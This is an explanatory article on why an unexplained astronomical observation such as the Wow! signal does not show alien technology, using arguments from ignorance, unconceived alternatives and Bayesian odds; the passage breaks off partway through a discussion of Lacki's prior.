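# Unexplained Observations and the Alien Hypothesis: Why "We Cannot Explain It" Is Not Evidence of Extraterrestrial Technology

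## How does the argument from an unexplained observation to alien technology run?

Since about 1960, astronomers have looked for signs of technology beyond Earth in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). They have made some observations that nobody could explain at the time, and a few still have no generally accepted explanation. Some people take such an observation as a sign that aliens caused it. Most of the astronomers and philosophers who have examined this inference reject it, often calling it "aliens of the gaps".

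The best-known case is the Wow! signal. On 15 August 1977, the Big Ear radio telescope at Ohio State University picked up a strong signal in a narrow band of frequencies near 1,420 megahertz, from the direction of Sagittarius. Hydrogen, the most common element, emits at that frequency, and many SETI researchers regard it as a natural choice for sending and listening for signals. The signal lasted 72 seconds, the time the telescope took to sweep past a fixed point on the sky. Jerry Ehman, a volunteer, circled the readout in red and wrote "Wow!" beside it. Observers at Big Ear searched the region again over the next 22 years but never found the signal, as Williams (2026) recounts in *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX*. Williams quotes Seth Shostak, the senior astronomer at the SETI Institute: "Nobody has ever found another explanation for what that might have been." Astronomers have proposed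 several explanations, including a hydrogen cloud that suddenly brightened, but nobody has proved one. Shostak compared the signal to chains that rattle in the attic once and then never again, and did not go on to claim that it came from aliens.

Someone who does not stop there reasons roughly as follows:

1. The telescope recorded a signal with certain features.
2. Investigators have compared the signal with natural sources, human transmitters and faults in the equipment, and none of these explains it.
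3. If none of the non-alien explanations that people have come up with works, then the cause was not a non-alien one.
4. Extraterrestrial technology could produce such a signal.
5. Therefore extraterrestrial technology produced it.

"Non-alien" here covers every cause other than extraterrestrial technology, whether or not anyone has thought of it yet. The argument is valid on that definition, because premises 2 and 3 together rule out everything except aliens. Premise 4 is there only to answer the objection that aliens could not have done it either. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which people who argue this way seldom state. That premise is false whenever the real cause is one that nobody has thought of.

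*Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), a study of what different search strategies could establish, compares this argument to Sherlock Holmes's method of eliminating the alternatives and keeping what remains. The final step is valid, because if we set aside supernatural causes and no non-alien cause is at work, the probability of aliens is 1 by deduction. The paper discusses the method under the heading "Incomplete Natural Understanding", which describes the difficulty, since nobody has a full list of what nature can do.

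### Signals and artifacts

How often researchers encounter this inference depends a good deal on what they are looking for. In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2021) divides the field into searches for communicative signals and searches for artifacts. Both date from the start of the field. In 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison pointed out that radio could carry messages between stars, and in 1960 Frank Drake began listening for them. Freeman Dyson suggested looking for the waste heat of alien industry the same year. Observable effects of technology, whether signals or artifacts, are now called technosignatures, a term Jill Tarter coined in 2007.

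People who look for signals have an advantage, because physics limits what a natural source can do. The motion of atoms in a gas shifts the frequency of the light they emit, so any natural spectral line has a minimum width, and a narrower line must come from a transmitter. Flashes have a similar limit, since a source cannot normally brighten and fade faster than light can cross it, and a natural source must be large to be visible between the stars. (Jets of matter that travel towards Earth at nearly the speed of light can be an exception.) A sufficiently narrow or brief signal from beyond Earth would therefore be what Wright calls dispositive, meaning that it would settle the matter alone. It is hard to show that a signal came from beyond Earth, though, because human transmitters produce narrow tones all the time.

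Artifact searches cover nearly everything else, from derelict probes in the Solar System to industrial gases in the air of distant planets. Dyson's idea best shows how they work. A star like the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, while humanity generates something like 10¹³. A civilisation that wanted more energy could surround its star with collectors, now known as a Dyson sphere. Because energy cannot be destroyed, the collectors would have to give it off again as heat, which a telescope could detect as infrared light. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) favour this approach in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* because it requires almost no guesses about alien motives. It relies on the conservation of energy, the laws of thermodynamics and the premise that nothing travels much faster than light.

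The drawback is that warm dust around a star also glows in the infrared. An artifact searcher therefore measures the infrared excess of many stars, ranks them, and studies the top ones with observations that might tell dust from machinery. The searcher removes the objects identified as natural, leaving those nobody has explained yet. Some searches go further and do not model a Dyson sphere or any other specific artifact. The astronomer George Djorgovski called this "generalized SETI". Searchers go through a catalogue and pick out objects that are unusual in any respect, on the ground that alien technology would have to look very unlike nature to persuade anyone.

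A searcher of this kind routinely accepts premises 1 and 2. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) say in *The Search for Technosignatures* that searching without a fixed idea of alien technology means searching for anomalies, and that an anomaly is anomalous only relative to some theory and some chosen threshold. A change in either can produce new unexplained objects without any change in the sky. This is why the inference turns up most often in the artifact branch. It also occurs in the signal branch, as the Wow! signal shows. That signal had no modulation that could have carried a message and was never detected again, so there is little to examine beyond the fact that it happened.

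### Where the name comes from

Wright and colleagues warned against an "aliens of the gaps" approach while planning such an artifact search, a survey of other galaxies for waste heat. They started from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. If so, a researcher who assumes a sufficiently advanced technology can explain any observation, even one that seems to break the laws of nature.

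They objected that such hypotheses may be difficult or impossible to disprove. Because the builders' abilities and purposes are unknown, a defender can say of any new observation that the aliens wanted it that way. They also objected that the hypothesis has little or no support beyond the facts that the observation has no natural explanation so far and that aliens may exist. Because those two facts are the same for every anomaly, they support aliens equally well as the cause of a strange radio tone or an oddly shaped galaxy, which suggests that they are weak evidence in either case.

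They called this reasoning "philosophically problematic", which is milder than "fallacy", and they had reason to be careful. Their own method for getting from a strange object to a discovery is to rule out every natural origin, and they admit they may never finish doing so. They wanted to combine it with searches for signals, which could supply the positive proof that a strange object cannot. They also rejected the opposite assumption, that technology never explains anything in the sky.

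Similar wording appeared the year before. Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, wrote of "extraterrestrials-of-the-gaps" explanations and summed up their reasoning as follows: we do not understand how it works, therefore it is extraterrestrial intelligence. In July 2013 Scientific American's *How Beliefs in Extraterrestrials and Intelligent Design Are Similar* made the same criticism of television programmes that credit aliens with the pyramids, and called these aliens small-g gods of the archaeological gaps. The pyramids are not such a gap, since archaeologists have found the copper tools, half-finished blocks and pictures of workers hauling the stones on sleds.

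All of these writers were borrowing from theology. First Things' *Does God Live in the Gaps?* opens with a passage from lectures of 1893 in which the Scottish evangelist Henry Drummond scolded fellow Christians who searched the books of science for "gaps which they will fill up with God". If God lives in the gaps in our knowledge, he asked, what happens when science fills them? Dietrich Bonhoeffer made the same point in a 1944 letter from a Nazi prison, writing that a God who serves as a stopgap is always in retreat. These early critics were believers who worried about the harm to faith.

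The parallel with aliens holds for the form of the argument but only partly for its content. Aliens, if they exist, are physical beings who obey the same laws as everything else, and astronomers can look for them with telescopes. An appeal to aliens can therefore be a good scientific hypothesis, provided that someone uses it to do more than fill a gap in our knowledge.

### Proposing, testing, accepting

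Much of the dispute over alien hypotheses comes from confusing proposing a hypothesis with testing or accepting it. Someone who proposes an alien hypothesis says that alien technology might have caused an observation. Someone who tests it looks for something that would turn out differently if the hypothesis were true, and someone who accepts it concludes that alien technology did cause the observation. "Aliens of the gaps" is an objection to accepting the hypothesis without testing it. The objection doesn't apply to proposing the hypothesis, and still less to testing it.

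The catalogue in Lacki, Brzycki and colleagues' *One of Everything* (2020) shows the difference in practice. It lists 816 targets for Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year programme that searches for artificial radio and optical signals, and includes a section for objects that astronomers cannot fully explain. Lacki and colleagues think non-artificial explanations are far likelier for these objects. They still want to observe them, because there is a small chance that evidence of alien technology is already visible, and because it helps to know in advance which natural objects can look like technology. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) takes a similar position on unidentified aerial phenomena, the current term for UFOs. It finds the case that they are alien technology unconvincing but supports studying them as long as they remain unexplained.

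In the autumn of 2026, one radio signal went from a possible alien transmission to likely interference within weeks. Astronomers in China had searched 33 planetary systems with FAST, the world's largest single-dish radio telescope, and one narrow tone, near the red star K2-155, passed their early filters. In early October, Anderson (2026) raised the possibility of an alien origin in a headline, *Is this an alien radio signal from a super-Earth exoplanet?* By November, *Chinese astronomers searched 33 star systems for alien signals* (2026) reported that the clues pointed to interference on Earth.

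No candidate has been confirmed as alien technology. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) notes that no candidate radio signal had ever been detected again in follow-up observations. In June 2026, Williams found many cases in which nobody could exclude aliens and none with definitive evidence for them. In September, Starr's *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* (2026), about the FAST search, reported no concrete sign of any alien life. The most recent news item is *Scientists Detect Dozens Of Mysterious Space Signals While Looking For Aliens* (2026), published on 1 December by Shenandoah Country Q102, a local American radio station. The "dozens" are 25 radio signals that researchers have flagged for a closer look, and the researchers have no proof of contact.

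### Odds before and after

People who cite an unexplained signal as evidence of aliens usually claim that it makes aliens likely, or at least more likely. Few claim that it proves aliens exist. Judging the weaker claim requires some vocabulary from probability theory.

The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before the new observation comes in. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiply the prior odds between the two hypotheses by the Bayes factor, and the result is the posterior odds, the odds after the observation:

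posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Or, with A for one hypothesis, N for its rival and O for the observation, where P(O | A) means the probability of O if A is true:

P(A | O) / P(N | O) = [P(A) / P(N)] × [P(O | A) / P(O | N)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a fire in a house are 1 to 1,000 on any given evening. The smoke alarm goes off on 95 out of 100 evenings with a fire and on 1 out of 100 evenings without one, mostly because of burnt toast. If it goes off tonight, the Bayes factor is 0.95 / 0.01, or 95, so the posterior odds of a fire are 95 to 1,000, a probability of a little under 9 per cent. The alarm is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 95, but a fire is still unlikely. The sensible response is to go and look, which tests whether there is a fire.

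Proposing, testing and accepting a hypothesis fit into this scheme fairly easily. Anyone who seriously proposes an alien hypothesis gives it a prior probability above zero. A test is worth the telescope time if its possible results have Bayes factors far from 1. Accepting the hypothesis requires high posterior odds, which even a large Bayes factor may not produce when the prior odds are very low.

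A householder could find all the numbers for the smoke alarm by keeping a diary, but nobody can find them all for the Wow! signal. P(O | A) depends on how often alien transmitters, if there are any, send out a tone like that one. P(O | N) depends on how often anything else, whether in space or near the telescope in Ohio, produces the same trace. Astronomers can estimate the part of P(O | N) that comes from causes they know about. The rest comes from causes they have not thought of, and ruling out every known explanation does not change that part.

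## Why does having no explanation fail to support the alien one?

The weak point of the argument is the step from not having found a non-alien cause to there not being one.

### Arguments from ignorance

Logicians call this kind of inference an argument from ignorance. It takes a claim to be true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. The textbook example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), a paper on how two schools of argument theory treat the form, notes that medieval authors used it to prove the existence of God and that people now use it more often for extraterrestrial life. The same form can also be used to conclude that God does not exist because nobody has proved that God does, so the form alone cannot establish either conclusion.

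The name "argument from ignorance" goes back to John Locke, who used it in 1690 in a slightly different sense, as Hinton (2018) points out in *On Arguments from Ignorance*. Locke was describing a debating tactic in which one person demands that the other accept a proof or "assign a better". A believer in an alien signal does something close to this by asking a sceptic, "What else could it be?" A sceptic with no answer has lost a point in the debate, but the signal is no more likely to be alien than before.

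Some arguments from ignorance are good, as the philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996). One of his examples, which Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) discuss in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, is a railway timetable. If the timetable does not list Hatfield as a stop for the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle, you can reasonably conclude that the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. Philosophers call such a record epistemically closed, meaning that it contains every fact of the relevant kind. Walton contrasts this with Aristotle's works. Some of them have not survived, so we cannot conclude that Aristotle never discussed a subject just because the surviving works do not mention it.

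On Hinton's account, any reasonable argument from ignorance relies on a premise, usually unspoken, that if the claim were false, we would probably have evidence against it. In the alien case, the premise is that if something other than aliens had caused the signal, astronomers would have identified it by now. But nobody can vouch for a list of everything that might make a radio telescope record a 72-second tone, the way a railway company can vouch for its timetable.

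Closure can also be partial. Hahn and colleagues imagine a staff picnic whose organiser says Smith hasn't declined. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, you learn almost nothing about whether he is coming. If everybody has replied, he is coming. In between, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

They put this into Bayesian terms with the example of a drug that has shown no toxic effects in tests. Let h be the prior probability that the drug is toxic, n the probability that the tests show an effect if it is toxic, and l the probability that they show none if it is safe. Then:

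P(safe | no effects found) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug has a 0.5 probability of being safe before testing, and that the tests flag 90% of toxic drugs and clear 90% of safe ones. If the tests find no toxicity, the probability that the drug is safe rises to 0.9. If the tests flagged only 10% of toxic drugs, the same result would leave the probability at 0.5. Likewise, when an astronomer searches for a non-alien cause and finds none, that is evidence against such a cause only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed.

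Hahn and colleagues also asked 72 Cardiff undergraduates to rate arguments about train stops, library books, hospital procedures and a secret treaty on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of these, like the argument about ghosts, concluded that something exists because there was no evidence against it. They averaged about 3.4. But the argument that a book must be on the shelf because the library catalogue did not record it as absent averaged about 6.2. The experiment measured what people find convincing, which may differ from what is sound, but the students evidently did not treat this form of argument as worthless.

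Many philosophers say that people who argue for ghosts from a lack of disproof illegitimately shift the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this names the weakness without explaining it, because a lack of disproof is sometimes a good reason to believe something. They argue that the case for ghosts is weak because our tests would be bad at detecting ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. The tests behind the alien argument are similarly weak, since a search through known causes cannot find an unknown one. It is much less clear that aliens are as improbable as ghosts.

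### A choice with options missing

The argument also relies on a false choice between a known natural cause and aliens. The cause could instead be an unknown natural process, human technology, or an error in the instrument or the analysis.

The astronomer William Sinton made this kind of mistake in the 1950s, as *Confidence of Life Detection* (Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, 2023) recounts. He found dark bands in the infrared spectrum of Mars and took them as evidence of vegetation. He considered carbonate minerals as an alternative, rejected them, and concluded in 1959 that organic molecules had most probably produced the bands. By 1965 other researchers had traced the bands to deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the Earth's atmosphere, through which Sinton had observed the planet. Rejecting carbonates had not shown that the bands came from vegetation, because the real cause was not among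 the explanations he had compared.

The missing option can also be human technology. In September 2020 the Pan-STARRS survey telescope in Hawaii detected an object called 2020 SO. Something besides gravity was pushing it, and it had no comet's tail to explain the push. It turned out to be a stray rocket booster from a Moon mission decades earlier, as the philosopher Christopher Cowie (2023) mentions in *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Anyone choosing only between a natural object and an alien one would have been wrong.

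A person can also decline to choose. *Conceptualizing fallacies* compares Walton's view with that of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who regard every argument from ignorance as a fallacy. In their view, people who argue this way forget that they have their own burden of proof, and assume that a discussion must end with one side winning, when it can also end with "we do not know." Van Eemeren and Grootendorst do not object to the reasonable cases that Walton collected but class them as a different kind of argument, so the dispute is largely about the name.

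Walton also classed some advice about action as argument from ignorance. If you don't know that a gun is unloaded, he wrote, it may be prudent to assume that it is loaded. Hinton objects that nobody infers from this that the gun *is* loaded, and that people only act as though it were. Similarly, people can test an alien hypothesis without accepting it.

### What an alien hypothesis has to claim

Cowie worked out a general account of alien hypotheses from the debate over 'Oumuamua, an object from interstellar space that the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb has argued is an alien artefact. On this account, anyone who defends such a hypothesis has to make a negative claim and a positive one. The negative claim is that the prospects for a natural explanation are poor. The positive claim is that aliens do better, and it has two parts:

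- The *conditional claim*: if there were alien technology of the right kind, it would explain the observation.
- The *encounter claim* (Cowie calls it "the non-conditional claim"): it is reasonably likely that there is such technology for us to come across.

Aliens, if present, could explain almost any observation, since their abilities are unknown. This is often what impresses people about an alien hypothesis, but Cowie gives an example to show why it isn't enough. A man comes home and hears church music, which his grandfather loved to listen to in the house. If his grandfather were there, that would explain the music very well, but he died long ago, so it is not a good explanation.

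The alien case differs somewhat from the grandfather case, because nobody knows that there are no aliens. Cowie claims only that we have very little idea how likely alien technology is. We don't know how much other intelligent life there is in the galaxy, if any, or whether it builds things or sends them to other stars. In *The ‘Oumuamua Controversy* (2021), Cowie notes that published estimates of the number of detectable species in the galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

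The claim that we have encountered alien technology is also much stronger than the claim that intelligent aliens exist. *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* reports that 58.2 per cent of the astrobiologists surveyed by Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues in 2024 agreed that intelligent extraterrestrial life is likely to exist somewhere in the universe, and only 10.2 per cent disagreed. A species in a distant galaxy would make the majority right, but it would not make alien machines any more likely to be within reach of our telescopes. Cowie argues that even if a million planets in our own galaxy each had a species like ours that had sent out a probe like Voyager 2, we would probably never meet one of the probes, because space is enormous and Voyager 2 is tiny.

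Other things being equal, the encounter claim is harder to support for a Dyson sphere than for a thin sail that drifts on starlight. Any species that can build the sphere can presumably build the sail, but one that can build the sail may be far from able to build the sphere.

Suppose the encounter claim is unknown, and suppose first that the argument is an inference to the best explanation, which compares the alien explanation with the natural one and accepts the better one. This requires some idea of how good each explanation is. If nobody knows the prospects of coming across alien technology, nobody knows how good the alien explanation is, so nobody can say that it is the better one.

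A defender can reply that if we can't say the alien explanation is better, we can't say it is worse either. Cowie accepts this but thinks it is easy to misread as meaning that the two explanations are equally likely, which does not follow. For example, someone who knows nothing about a horse has no reason to give it an even chance against the favourite.

### Sherlock Holmes's rule

The defender might instead argue by elimination, rejecting the natural explanations one by one and keeping what is left. This seems to avoid the problem because it doesn't compare anything. Loeb has described the case for an alien 'Oumuamua in this way, citing Sherlock Holmes's rule that when you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be true.

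Holmes's rule is sound for the case he described, in which the list of options is complete and all but one are impossible. If a murderer must be one of five people in a locked house and four of them could not have done it, the fifth did. Astronomers studying an anomaly don't have a complete list, and usually none of their options is impossible. They have a few known explanations that look improbable but could still be true.

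Cowie shows how eliminating improbable explanations can mislead. Suppose scientists list every possible explanation for a strange phenomenon, ten in all. They find serious problems with nine and accept the tenth without examining it, though it may have worse problems than some of the nine. Cowie therefore proposes that nobody should argue by elimination when there is a reasonable chance that the remaining hypothesis is worse than one of the rejected ones.

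To apply this to aliens, we have to ask how unlikely an encounter might be on the most pessimistic reasonable estimate. Cowie cites a 2021 study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who modelled how long the evolutionary steps to intelligent life might take and compared that with how long planets stay habitable. In more than 99 per cent of their calculated outcomes, the chance that intelligent life emerges on a planet of the Earth's age was well under 1 per cent. Much more optimistic models exist, and Cowie does not claim that they are wrong. But as long as the pessimistic ones are reasonable, the alien hypothesis could easily be worse than the natural explanations that someone has ruled out, so elimination is the wrong method.

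Scientists who respond to alien hypotheses tend to point to natural explanations that could be true. Cowie thinks this does not answer Loeb, who agrees that a natural explanation is possible and says only that it is wildly improbable. Asking what supports the encounter claim is usually more effective. A defender can easily leave that claim unstated while dwelling on the faults of the natural explanations, since astronomers are often reluctant to argue about anything so speculative.

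Cowie's 2021 paper condenses all this into an "argument from uncertainty". An alien hypothesis is competitive only if we can reasonably be confident that there is a lot of technology-making life. We are very unsure whether there is, so the hypothesis is not competitive. The first premise seems too strong. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million can still beat a rival with a probability of one in a trillion, which is roughly Loeb's figure for a natural 'Oumuamua. So doubt about aliens is not enough to defeat an alien hypothesis if the natural explanations are really that improbable. But Loeb's figure covers only comets and asteroids of broadly familiar kinds, and leaves out unfamiliar natural objects.

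### Explanations that nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science call an explanation that nobody has thought of yet an "unconceived alternative", a term from Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Stanford argued that past scientists repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of and missed others that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted.

How seriously to take the possibility of a completely new kind of cause depends on how well we understand the subject. Cowie compares three cases. When a bridge collapses, engineers know roughly what the options are, so suggesting something completely new would be strange. In fundamental physics, researchers know there is a great deal they don't know. Our understanding of small bodies from outside the Solar System falls somewhere between the two.

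The astronomer Karen Meech, a critic of Loeb's hypothesis, gave Cowie the example of Pan, a small moon of Saturn. When astronomers first saw Pan's flattened shape, they had never seen anything like it and had no theory of how it had formed. Many then ran simulations and developed theories that reproduced it. Meech also points out that astronomers have hardly ever studied objects as small as 'Oumuamua, because they are too faint or because nobody thought them worth the telescope time. Since we have seen so few objects of that size, it is not very impressive that we have never seen one like 'Oumuamua.

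Planets around other stars have provided similar surprises. In 1995 astronomers announced the first planet known to orbit a Sun-like star, 51 Pegasi b, which goes round its star in four days. Another group had used the same method for twelve years without finding one. According to Vickers (2020) in *Expecting the unexpected in the search for extraterrestrial life*, the shortest orbit that group had considered was 40 days, which must have seemed extremely short at the time. These leading experts had considered too narrow a range of possibilities, since their shortest orbit was ten times as long as the planet's.

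Vickers, Cowie and colleagues apply the idea to the search for alien life, where researchers have often concluded that life probably caused an observation because they knew of no non-biological explanation. Besides Sinton's bands, they discuss ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica. In 1996 a team led by David McKay accepted that each of its odd features was easy to explain without life, but argued that the combination was not. Later work gradually undermined this argument, and in 2022 another team presented evidence that chemical reactions on early Mars had produced the supposed traces of microbes. Researchers also once knew of no way for oxygen to build up in a planet's atmosphere without life, but they now know of several.

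Vickers and colleagues picked these examples as cautionary tales, so they show that the inference can fail but not how often it does. The examples are also about life, not technology. More usefully, the paper distinguishes whether researchers have ruled out all the known alternatives from how thoroughly anyone has looked for unknown ones. Researchers tend to run the two together. If nobody has begun to look for unknown alternatives, ruling out the known ones gives almost no support to the explanation that remains. If many teams have looked for decades and found nothing plausible, an argument by elimination can justify high confidence. Even Stanford accepts that scientists are often right to think they have exhausted the plausible explanations. For most possible signs of life, Vickers and colleagues think research is much nearer to the first of these extremes.

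SETI observations differ in how much room they leave for a natural cause nobody has thought of. Physicists understand very well how narrow a natural radio line can be, so a narrower one leaves little room for such a cause. A star that dims in an odd pattern leaves far more. An appeal to unknown causes is therefore weaker for the radio line than for the star, and sceptics cannot use it to dismiss every observation.

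The probability that an observation has a cause nobody has thought of is hard to estimate. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) examines a survey for life in which researchers leave open how often something else could produce the same sign. The evidence then favors life only after an extraordinarily large number of detections.

### How much an anomaly is worth

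An unexplained observation may still have some bearing on whether aliens exist. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, describe the textbook examples of the fallacy as "not unsound but simply weak", and that description also fits the alien argument.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that telescopes record a million odd signals, and that aliens sent one of them. Investigators find the causes of 90 per cent of the others, and never mistake the alien signal for something else. About 100,000 signals remain unexplained, including the alien one. Before anyone investigated, the chance that any given signal was alien was one in a million. For a signal that investigators have failed to explain, it is about one in 100,000. The failure makes an alien origin about ten times more likely, but still very unlikely. It is therefore correct to say that the signal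 is slightly better evidence for aliens than it was before, but wrong to say that it probably came from them.

Even the small increase depends on the investigators being able to find non-alien causes. If they could not explain any of the ordinary signals, all million would remain unexplained, and each would still have a one-in-a-million chance of being alien. If they could explain 99.99 per cent of them, only about 100 would remain, and each would have about a 1 per cent chance of being alien. An unexplained signal is therefore much stronger evidence in a field that can explain nearly all the others.

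Cowie therefore concludes that people who hope to find alien technology should want astronomers to learn as much as possible about unusual natural objects, because that leaves less room for unconceived alternatives. It would also leave fewer unexplained observations. The prior odds of alien technology could change too. If a rover found fossil microbes on Mars, it might be reasonable to think that life is common in the universe, and perhaps that technology is less rare than pessimists suppose, although Cowie regards both inferences as open to dispute.

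## What does "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" mean?

People who reject an alien explanation often quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." Sagan was open to the search for aliens. In 1982 he and 72 other scientists signed a petition, which Wright quotes, arguing that only observation can test whether extraterrestrial intelligence exists. His maxim is about how much to believe once someone has looked and found something odd.

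### From Hume to *Cosmos*

The philosopher David Hume set out the idea in "Of Miracles" (1748). He wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and argued that testimony is worth less the more unusual the event it describes. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) and Deming's *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016) both quote his passage on testimony, from different editions. To believe a report of a miracle, Hume wanted testimony whose falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. He was comparing how unlikely the miracle was with how unlikely it was that the witness was wrong.

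Hume distinguished miracles from surprising events. Someone from a hot country should want strong testimony before believing that water turns solid in the cold, but freezing doesn't contradict their experience, because they have never seen cold weather. A lump of lead hanging in the air would be a miracle, because it contradicts everything anyone has seen lead do.

Similar wording is older than Hume's essay. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) begins its chronology of the phrase with Benjamin Bayly, who wrote in 1708 that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". Believers as well as sceptics used the idea. In 1824 the clergyman William Craig Brownlee used it against the Quakers, whose women prophets could not work miracles. A 1911 book defending spirit photography included the sentence "Extraordinary claims demand extraordinary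 evidence", then offered examples of spirit photography as that evidence.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained why the idea is right. He wrote in 1810, and again in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* a few years later, that the more extraordinary an event is, "the greater the need of its being supported by strong proofs". The less likely an event is, the more likely it is that a witness who reports it is lying or mistaken. Laplace's example of an extraordinary event was drawing the one black ball from an urn that also holds 999,999 white ones. Suppose a witness names the colour correctly 99 times out of 100. In a million draws, with the ball replaced each time, she would see the black ball about once and wrongly report it about 10,000 times. So even though she is right 99% of the time, she is almost certainly mistaken when she says "black".

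The modern wording comes from Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist who studied claims of the paranormal. In a 1975 letter to *Parapsychology Review*, he wrote, "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof." He compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands last Saturday with one who saw two men floating in the air. Both may be right, he wrote, but scientists will want more evidence from the second. His 1978 article *On the Extraordinary* used a singular version: "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof." He later explained that he had based the phrase on Hume and Laplace.

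Sagan changed "proof" to "evidence". The earliest example of his wording that Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, could find is from the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. Sagan also used it in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, when discussing levitation, visits by alien spacecraft and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. Just before it, he wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued". Skepticblog misdates the book to 1974, which would put him ahead of Truzzi. He repeated the maxim on 14 December 1980 in his television series *Cosmos*, in an episode about claims that aliens had visited Earth.

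Truzzi grew unhappy with the way people used the phrase, and called Sagan's version "almost the war cry of some scoffers". Truzzi had helped to found a committee of sceptics in 1976. Rensberger (1978) reported in *Skeptics Criticized on Paranormal Issue* that he had split from the committee because he thought its members were more interested in denouncing reports of the paranormal than in investigating them fairly.

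### The maxim in numbers

Wright calls the maxim essentially a paraphrase of Bayes's theorem. In these terms, an extraordinary claim has very low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence has a very large Bayes factor.

Suppose the prior odds that a particular signal is alien are one to a million. Astronomers then make an observation with a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of aliens, so the posterior odds are

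(1 / 1,000,000) × 1,000 = 1 / 1,000

A factor of 1,000 would settle most everyday questions, but here it leaves odds of a thousand to one against aliens. To reach odds of ten to one in favour, astronomers would need a factor of

10 ÷ (1 / 1,000,000) = 10,000,000

The same calculation for other prior odds gives:

| Prior odds | Odds after a Bayes factor of 1,000 | Bayes factor needed for 10 to 1 in favour |
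|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 to 1 | 100 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 to 1 million | 1 to 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1 to 1 billion | 1 to 1 million | 10 billion |

If Truzzi's two witnesses are equally honest and have equally good eyesight, both reports can have a Bayes factor of 1,000. The handshake belongs near the top row of the table, so we believe it, but the floating men belong below the bottom row, so we don't believe that report.

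On this reading, "extraordinary" describes only the size of the Bayes factor. Ordinary observations, such as measuring how narrow a tone is or having a second observatory listen for it, can together produce a large factor, because the factors of independent observations multiply. Seven independent tests with a factor of ten each give a combined factor of ten million.

But the tests have to be independent. If a fault in one receiver could have produced all seven results, the seven may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fault or a hoax would have produced everything the astronomers saw, the total factor cannot exceed 10,000, however many results they collect. This is Hume's test again, since it compares the chance that the event happened with the chance that the report is wrong.

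In *Carl Sagan was wrong*, the astrobiologist Sean McMahon objects that some extraordinary claims need only ordinary evidence. His example is the claim that every minute you breathe in a few molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. A breath contains about 10²² molecules, and the atmosphere has about 10²² times the volume of a breath, so once Caesar's molecules had spread out evenly, each breath contained about one of them. Anyone can check this with a textbook and a little arithmetic.

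The example is a good one, but it mainly shows that "extraordinary" can mean either surprising or improbable. The claim about Caesar is surprising, though not improbable given what chemists know about air, and a person who is astonished by it has just not done the calculation. The Bayesian version of the maxim applies to claims that are improbable given everything we know, whether or not they surprise us.

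### What should the prior be?

Cowie pointed out that "this object is theirs" is a much stronger claim than "aliens exist somewhere", so the two need separate priors. Suppose there is an 18 per cent chance that aliens exist, and that if they do, one in a million unusual radio tones comes from them. The prior probability that any given tone is alien is then 0.18 in a million. If someone proved that aliens exist but learned nothing about how often they transmit, that probability would rise less than sixfold, to one in a million. Most of the improbability comes from the link between aliens and the particular tone.

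The 18 per cent estimate comes from *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016), which looked for a fair starting probability that aliens exist anywhere in the observable Universe. The observable Universe contains roughly 10²¹ rocky planets. Nobody knows even roughly how likely intelligence is to arise on any one of them, but if the chance is well above 1 in 10²¹, aliens almost certainly exist somewhere, and if it is well below that, we are almost certainly alone.

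One approach is to treat every power of ten as equally likely, but then the answer depends on the smallest chance you allow. If that is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 21 of the 100 powers of ten favour the existence of aliens, so the probability that they exist is 21 per cent. If it is 10 to the power of −10¹²², the smallest value that Lacki thinks physics might allow, the probability falls to around 10⁻¹²². Someone with that prior could never come to believe in aliens, because whatever they saw, it would always be more likely that they were hallucinating or that somebody had faked it.

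Lacki's solution was to think about how many conditions a planet must meet before intelligence can arise. If each condition has an even chance of holding, ten conditions give a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and a hundred give about 1 in 10³⁰. We don't know even the order of magnitude of the number of conditions, so Lacki spread the prior evenly over its orders of magnitude. In terms of P, the chance of intelligence at one site, the prior is uniform in

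ln(1 − ln P)

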